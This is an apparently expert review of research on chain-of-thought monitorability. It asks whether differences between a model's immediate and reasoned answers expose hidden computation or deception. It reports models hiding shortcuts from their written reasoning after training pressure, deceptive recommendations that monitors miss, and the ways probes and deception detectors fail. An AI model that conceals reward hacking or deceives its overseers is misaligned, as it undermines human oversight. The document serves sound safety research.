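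### Right answers without written steps

The simplest way to measure the gap is to score a model on the same kind of problem with and without the chance to reason in writing. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) reports both scores for two small models.

| Model and task | Guessing | Immediate answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 17.9% | 17.8% | 51.1% |
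| Qwen3.5-4B, Logical Deduction | 16.7% | 58.0% | 85.0% |

DecisionDepth is an artificial task in which a model follows a short chain of rules to one of several named candidates. Llama's immediate answers were no better than chance, so there is no sign that it solved these problems internally. Qwen did far better than chance on Logical Deduction, a set of puzzles about five or seven objects. Assuming it guessed at random on every puzzle it couldn't solve, it solved about half of them without writing anything before its answer.

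Memorization is the main rival explanation. Logical Deduction belongs to a benchmark that has been public since 2022, so some of the puzzles may have been in Qwen's training data. Testing Qwen on newly generated problems of varying length would help distinguish memorization from internal computation. Memorized answers shouldn't help with new problems of any length, while a model that computes internally should succeed up to some number of steps and then fail.

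One right answer is also weak evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model can solve a type of five-option problem internally. If it can, it always answers correctly; otherwise it guesses. One correct answer raises that chance to 36%. Correct answers to four new versions in a row raise it to about 99%.

On new problems, small models show little unwritten reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests this with seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. For example, a model might read that Bob was born in 1962 and that Dan was born in the same year as Bob, and have to give Dan's birth year immediately. Even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat guessing (33.3%). The slight advantage in the largest runs mostly vanished when 500 tokens of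 background text were added to the prompt. Qwen3.5-4B has half as many parameters, so its 58% on Logical Deduction probably comes from different training, memorized puzzles or clues that rule out some of the options.

Larger and better-trained models can do more reasoning without a chain of thought. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that this ability improves as pretraining lowers a model's perplexity, and that some architecture changes improve it too. They call the ability an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor, but still expect chain-of-thought monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects more evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all the leading companies to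 publish the relationship for their own models.

Perplexity has recently been falling much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year. The figures come from text in OpenAI's own codebase, so progress on other text may differ. But if the link holds, unwritten reasoning is probably growing faster too.

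This growth makes a small gap harder to interpret. A problem that required written steps for last year's model may not require them for this year's, so researchers would have to retest each new model to see which problems it can solve without them. Small gaps would also become common on ordinary tasks, where they would show only that a model can do without its chain of thought, not that it is concealing anything. OpenAI's own tests already find that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models, according to a passage quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*.

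### Answers that come before the reasoning

A model may write a chain of thought even when it has already settled on an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for the moment of commitment with three methods, each applied to the reasoning up to a given point:

1. A probe, which is a small trained classifier, predicts the final answer from the model's activations so far.
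2. The researchers cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once.
3. A monitor, which is another language model, reads the text so far and reports which answer it indicates, if any.

If the probe or the forced answer matches the final answer long before the monitor can identify it, the model has reached an answer that it hasn't yet written. The table gives the average difference between how fast each method's accuracy rose and how fast the monitor's did. A value near zero means that the two rose at similar rates.

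| Model | Questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

MMLU questions mostly test recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that often take several steps. On MMLU, much of the written reasoning came after the model had settled on its answer. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

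However, the passages with backtracking and sudden realizations seem to reflect real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues found that these occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot.

Other studies find that models commit to an answer late. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two small Qwen models after each step of their reasoning on school maths problems. On problems they eventually got right, they could give the correct answer after the first step less than 5% of the time. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that decides whether to act or abstain. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.68, little better than the 0.631 available from the text alone, and it reached 0.976 only at the end. The paper warns that by then the activations may contain information copied from the explanation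 the model has just written.

Together, these results suggest that a model commits to an answer early when it can recall it and late when it has to calculate it. An early answer is therefore more suspicious on a problem that should need calculation than on a question of fact.

A probe that appears to detect a model's decision may also be detecting only the next word. When a chain of thought compares several candidates, the activations just before each name must contain what the model needs to write that name. Han and colleagues tested this on DecisionDepth by training separate probes for the next candidate mentioned and for the final answer. They applied both at points where Qwen3.5-4B was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. The probes identified the next candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from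 guessing. Elsewhere, probes could not identify the final answer sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, but they identified it 85.7% of the time one token before.

This objection probably doesn't account for the MMLU results. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with thinking enabled, their probe read the final answer much more strongly than the next candidate. They changed the model, task, probe type and positions all at once, so they can't tell which change reversed the result. Any study that uses a probe to determine when a model made a decision should include a second probe for the next word.

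Forced answers avoid that problem, but asking for an answer halfway through may cause the model to work out one it had not yet reached. A correct forced answer therefore shows that the model could reach the answer from that point, but it may not have already done so.

Changing the activations directly is a stronger test. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool. The probe sometimes succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. They then pushed the activations along the direction associated with the decision, which reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark. The model often wrote reasoning that rationalized the new decision instead of opposing it.

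These results show that early activations influence the choice, but the written reasoning may still contribute. Pushing the activations could change the reasoning, which could then change the action. Researchers could test for a direct effect by pushing the activations while keeping the written text fixed and checking whether the action still changes.

### What a useful chain of thought can leave out

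A large gap doesn't show that a model is reasoning openly. Written reasoning could raise accuracy from 18% to 51% and still omit something that determined the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families and found such failures at three levels of dependence on the chain of thought. It argues that a chain of thought isn't always monitorable when the model needs it to find the answer.

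Training can teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa) reported a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety card. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

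If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. Training a model on its own slow answers similarly weakens the warning sign without removing its cause.

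Comparing answers with and without written reasoning wouldn't necessarily have caught this. A model could need its chain of thought to write a program and still not mention there that the program exploits a flaw in the grading. The gap measures how much the written reasoning changes the answer, so it can't show whether that reasoning is complete.

### When deliberation changes the answer

In *Think Before You Lie* (March 2026), Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared models' immediate and reasoned answers to moral dilemmas, each with one honest and one deceptive option. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. For the fast answer, the researchers read the model's probabilities for the two options straight after the question. For the slow answer, they first had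 the model deliberate in writing for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or with no stated length.

The fast answer favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and less often when honesty meant giving up more. Deliberation made the honest option more likely in every model family tested, and longer deliberation generally had a larger effect. Humans, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to think.

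A difference between the fast and slow answers doesn't show that the slow one is the model's real belief and the fast one a slip. The study measures what models recommend to a user, not whether the models themselves deceive the user. A model that advises keeping quiet about the colleague may be stating its preference accurately in both answers, even if that preference changes between them. The change doesn't always go in the same direction either, since Yuan and colleagues cite research suggesting that deception increases with model size and with computation at the time of answering.

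The written reasoning often didn't show which way the model would decide. Yuan and colleagues took an equal number of honest and deceptive cases from Gemma 27B, cut off each chain of thought just before it revealed the decision, and had Gemini 3 Flash predict the outcome. Gemini was right for about 97% of the honest cases but only 53% of the deceptive ones, even though the text averaged nearly 1,000 words. If Gemini always chose one of the two outcomes, it caught about half of the deceptive recommendations with a false alarm rate of 3%, and mistook the reasoning behind the other half for reasoning that would end in honesty. Many chains of thought read like balanced lists of pros and cons, with no clear sign of what decided the outcome.

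Yuan and colleagues propose that deceptive answers occupy small, unstable regions of a model's internal space and that deliberation tends to move the model out of them. As evidence, they report that paraphrasing the question, resampling the answer or adding noise to the activations changed deceptive answers far more often than honest ones.

The resampling result is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model gives 80 honest and 20 deceptive answers to 100 dilemmas, and researchers then sample a second answer to each. The order of the two samples is arbitrary, so on average equal numbers of answers should change from deceptive to honest and from honest to deceptive. If 10 change in each direction, half of the deceptive answers have changed but only an eighth of the honest ones. This difference arises because honest answers are more common, whatever the shape of the internal space.

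Another of their tests is less open to this objection. They made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning, using equal numbers of cases that changed from honest to deceptive and the reverse. Runs of deceptive answers were shorter than runs of honest ones, even when the model's final answer was deceptive. This supports the idea that deceptive answers are harder for these models to maintain, and suggests that the number of reversals during reasoning could be a better warning than the difference between the first and last answers.

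Any such warning would need calibrating for each model, because deliberation turned deceptive answers honest in mostly different dilemmas from one model to the next. The average overlap was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Why deception detectors are hard to test

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, object that researchers lack reliable examples for testing any deception detector. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need cases they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty, and Smith and colleagues argue that existing cases don't meet that standard.

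Strategic deception can be hard to distinguish from a learned response. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, but the model may only be responding to the name as it was trained to, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. Similarly, a model prompted to play a dishonest character may lie only because it is following instructions. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere.

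The last problem affects the gap because a long chain of thought adds a lot of text to the model's context, so the fast and slow answers come from different contexts. If the answers differ, the first may have misreported the model's belief, or the belief may have changed since then.

Belief and intent may also have no simple internal counterpart, such as one direction in the activations that stands for "this is false" and another for "I want the user to believe it". An intention could instead depend on many interacting computations, none of which represents it alone. Smith and colleagues think that, in the worst case, there may be no definite answer to what a current language model believes or intends. Some internal states may still be simple, so each case is worth checking.

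The gap has the advantage that researchers can measure it from a model's answers alone, without first locating a belief. But they still need evidence of what the model believes before they can call one answer its belief and the other a lie, and neither answer provides that evidence.

A more basic limit is that the gap cannot reveal consistent deception. If a model gives the same false answer immediately and after any amount of reasoning, the gap is zero, just as it is for a factual error that the model always repeats. An honest model that notices and corrects a mistake has a large gap. Consistently deceptive models, which are the most important to detect, could therefore look more trustworthy than models that are merely uncertain.

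### A test with planted computation

Part of this objection has a practical answer, because hidden computation is easier to label than deceptive intent. Researchers could plant a known calculation in a model and check whether the gap reveals it:

1. Train one model to do a calculation that determines its answer without writing it down, such as adding up certain numbers in the question and choosing an option according to the total.
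2. Train a second model to do the same calculation in writing, and a third to memorize the answers to a fixed set of questions.
3. Change the numbers and confirm that the first model's answers change as the calculation predicts.
4. Measure the gap for all three models, on new questions and on the memorized set, and see how well it picks out the unwritten calculation.

Such a test could produce an AUROC for each warning sign: a correct immediate answer, early commitment and a change after deliberation. Researchers could vary the number of steps to find the smallest calculation that each sign detects. The third model would show how often memorization causes a false alarm. If the gap missed calculations that the researchers had planted, they would have little reason to trust it to detect unknown ones.

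A successful test would establish less than a failed one, because a calculation that arises in ordinary training might leave different signs from one that researchers plant. Success also would not show that the gap detects deception. Smith and colleagues consider purpose-trained models promising but point out that the motives and beliefs of these models are about as hard to determine as those of ordinary models.

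No study discussed here has run the full test, but several have run parts of it. Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the final answer to a model's activations, and their probe could recover it at a tenth of its full strength. This tests how sensitive the probe is to a planted signal, but the model did no extra computation. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) uses models with deliberately degraded chains of thought and restores much of the missing information through further training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) is about decoding the computation a model carries out across filler tokens, which have no meaning of their own.

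Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) provide perhaps the best starting point in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* They studied models that replace most of the written reasoning with a few internal states, and tested how well different monitors could tell whether a model had relied on a hint in the question. Success depended more on the task and on how much access the monitor had to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written out. Because they supply the hint, they could also test whether a difference between the model's answers before and after its internal steps is a sign that it used the hint.
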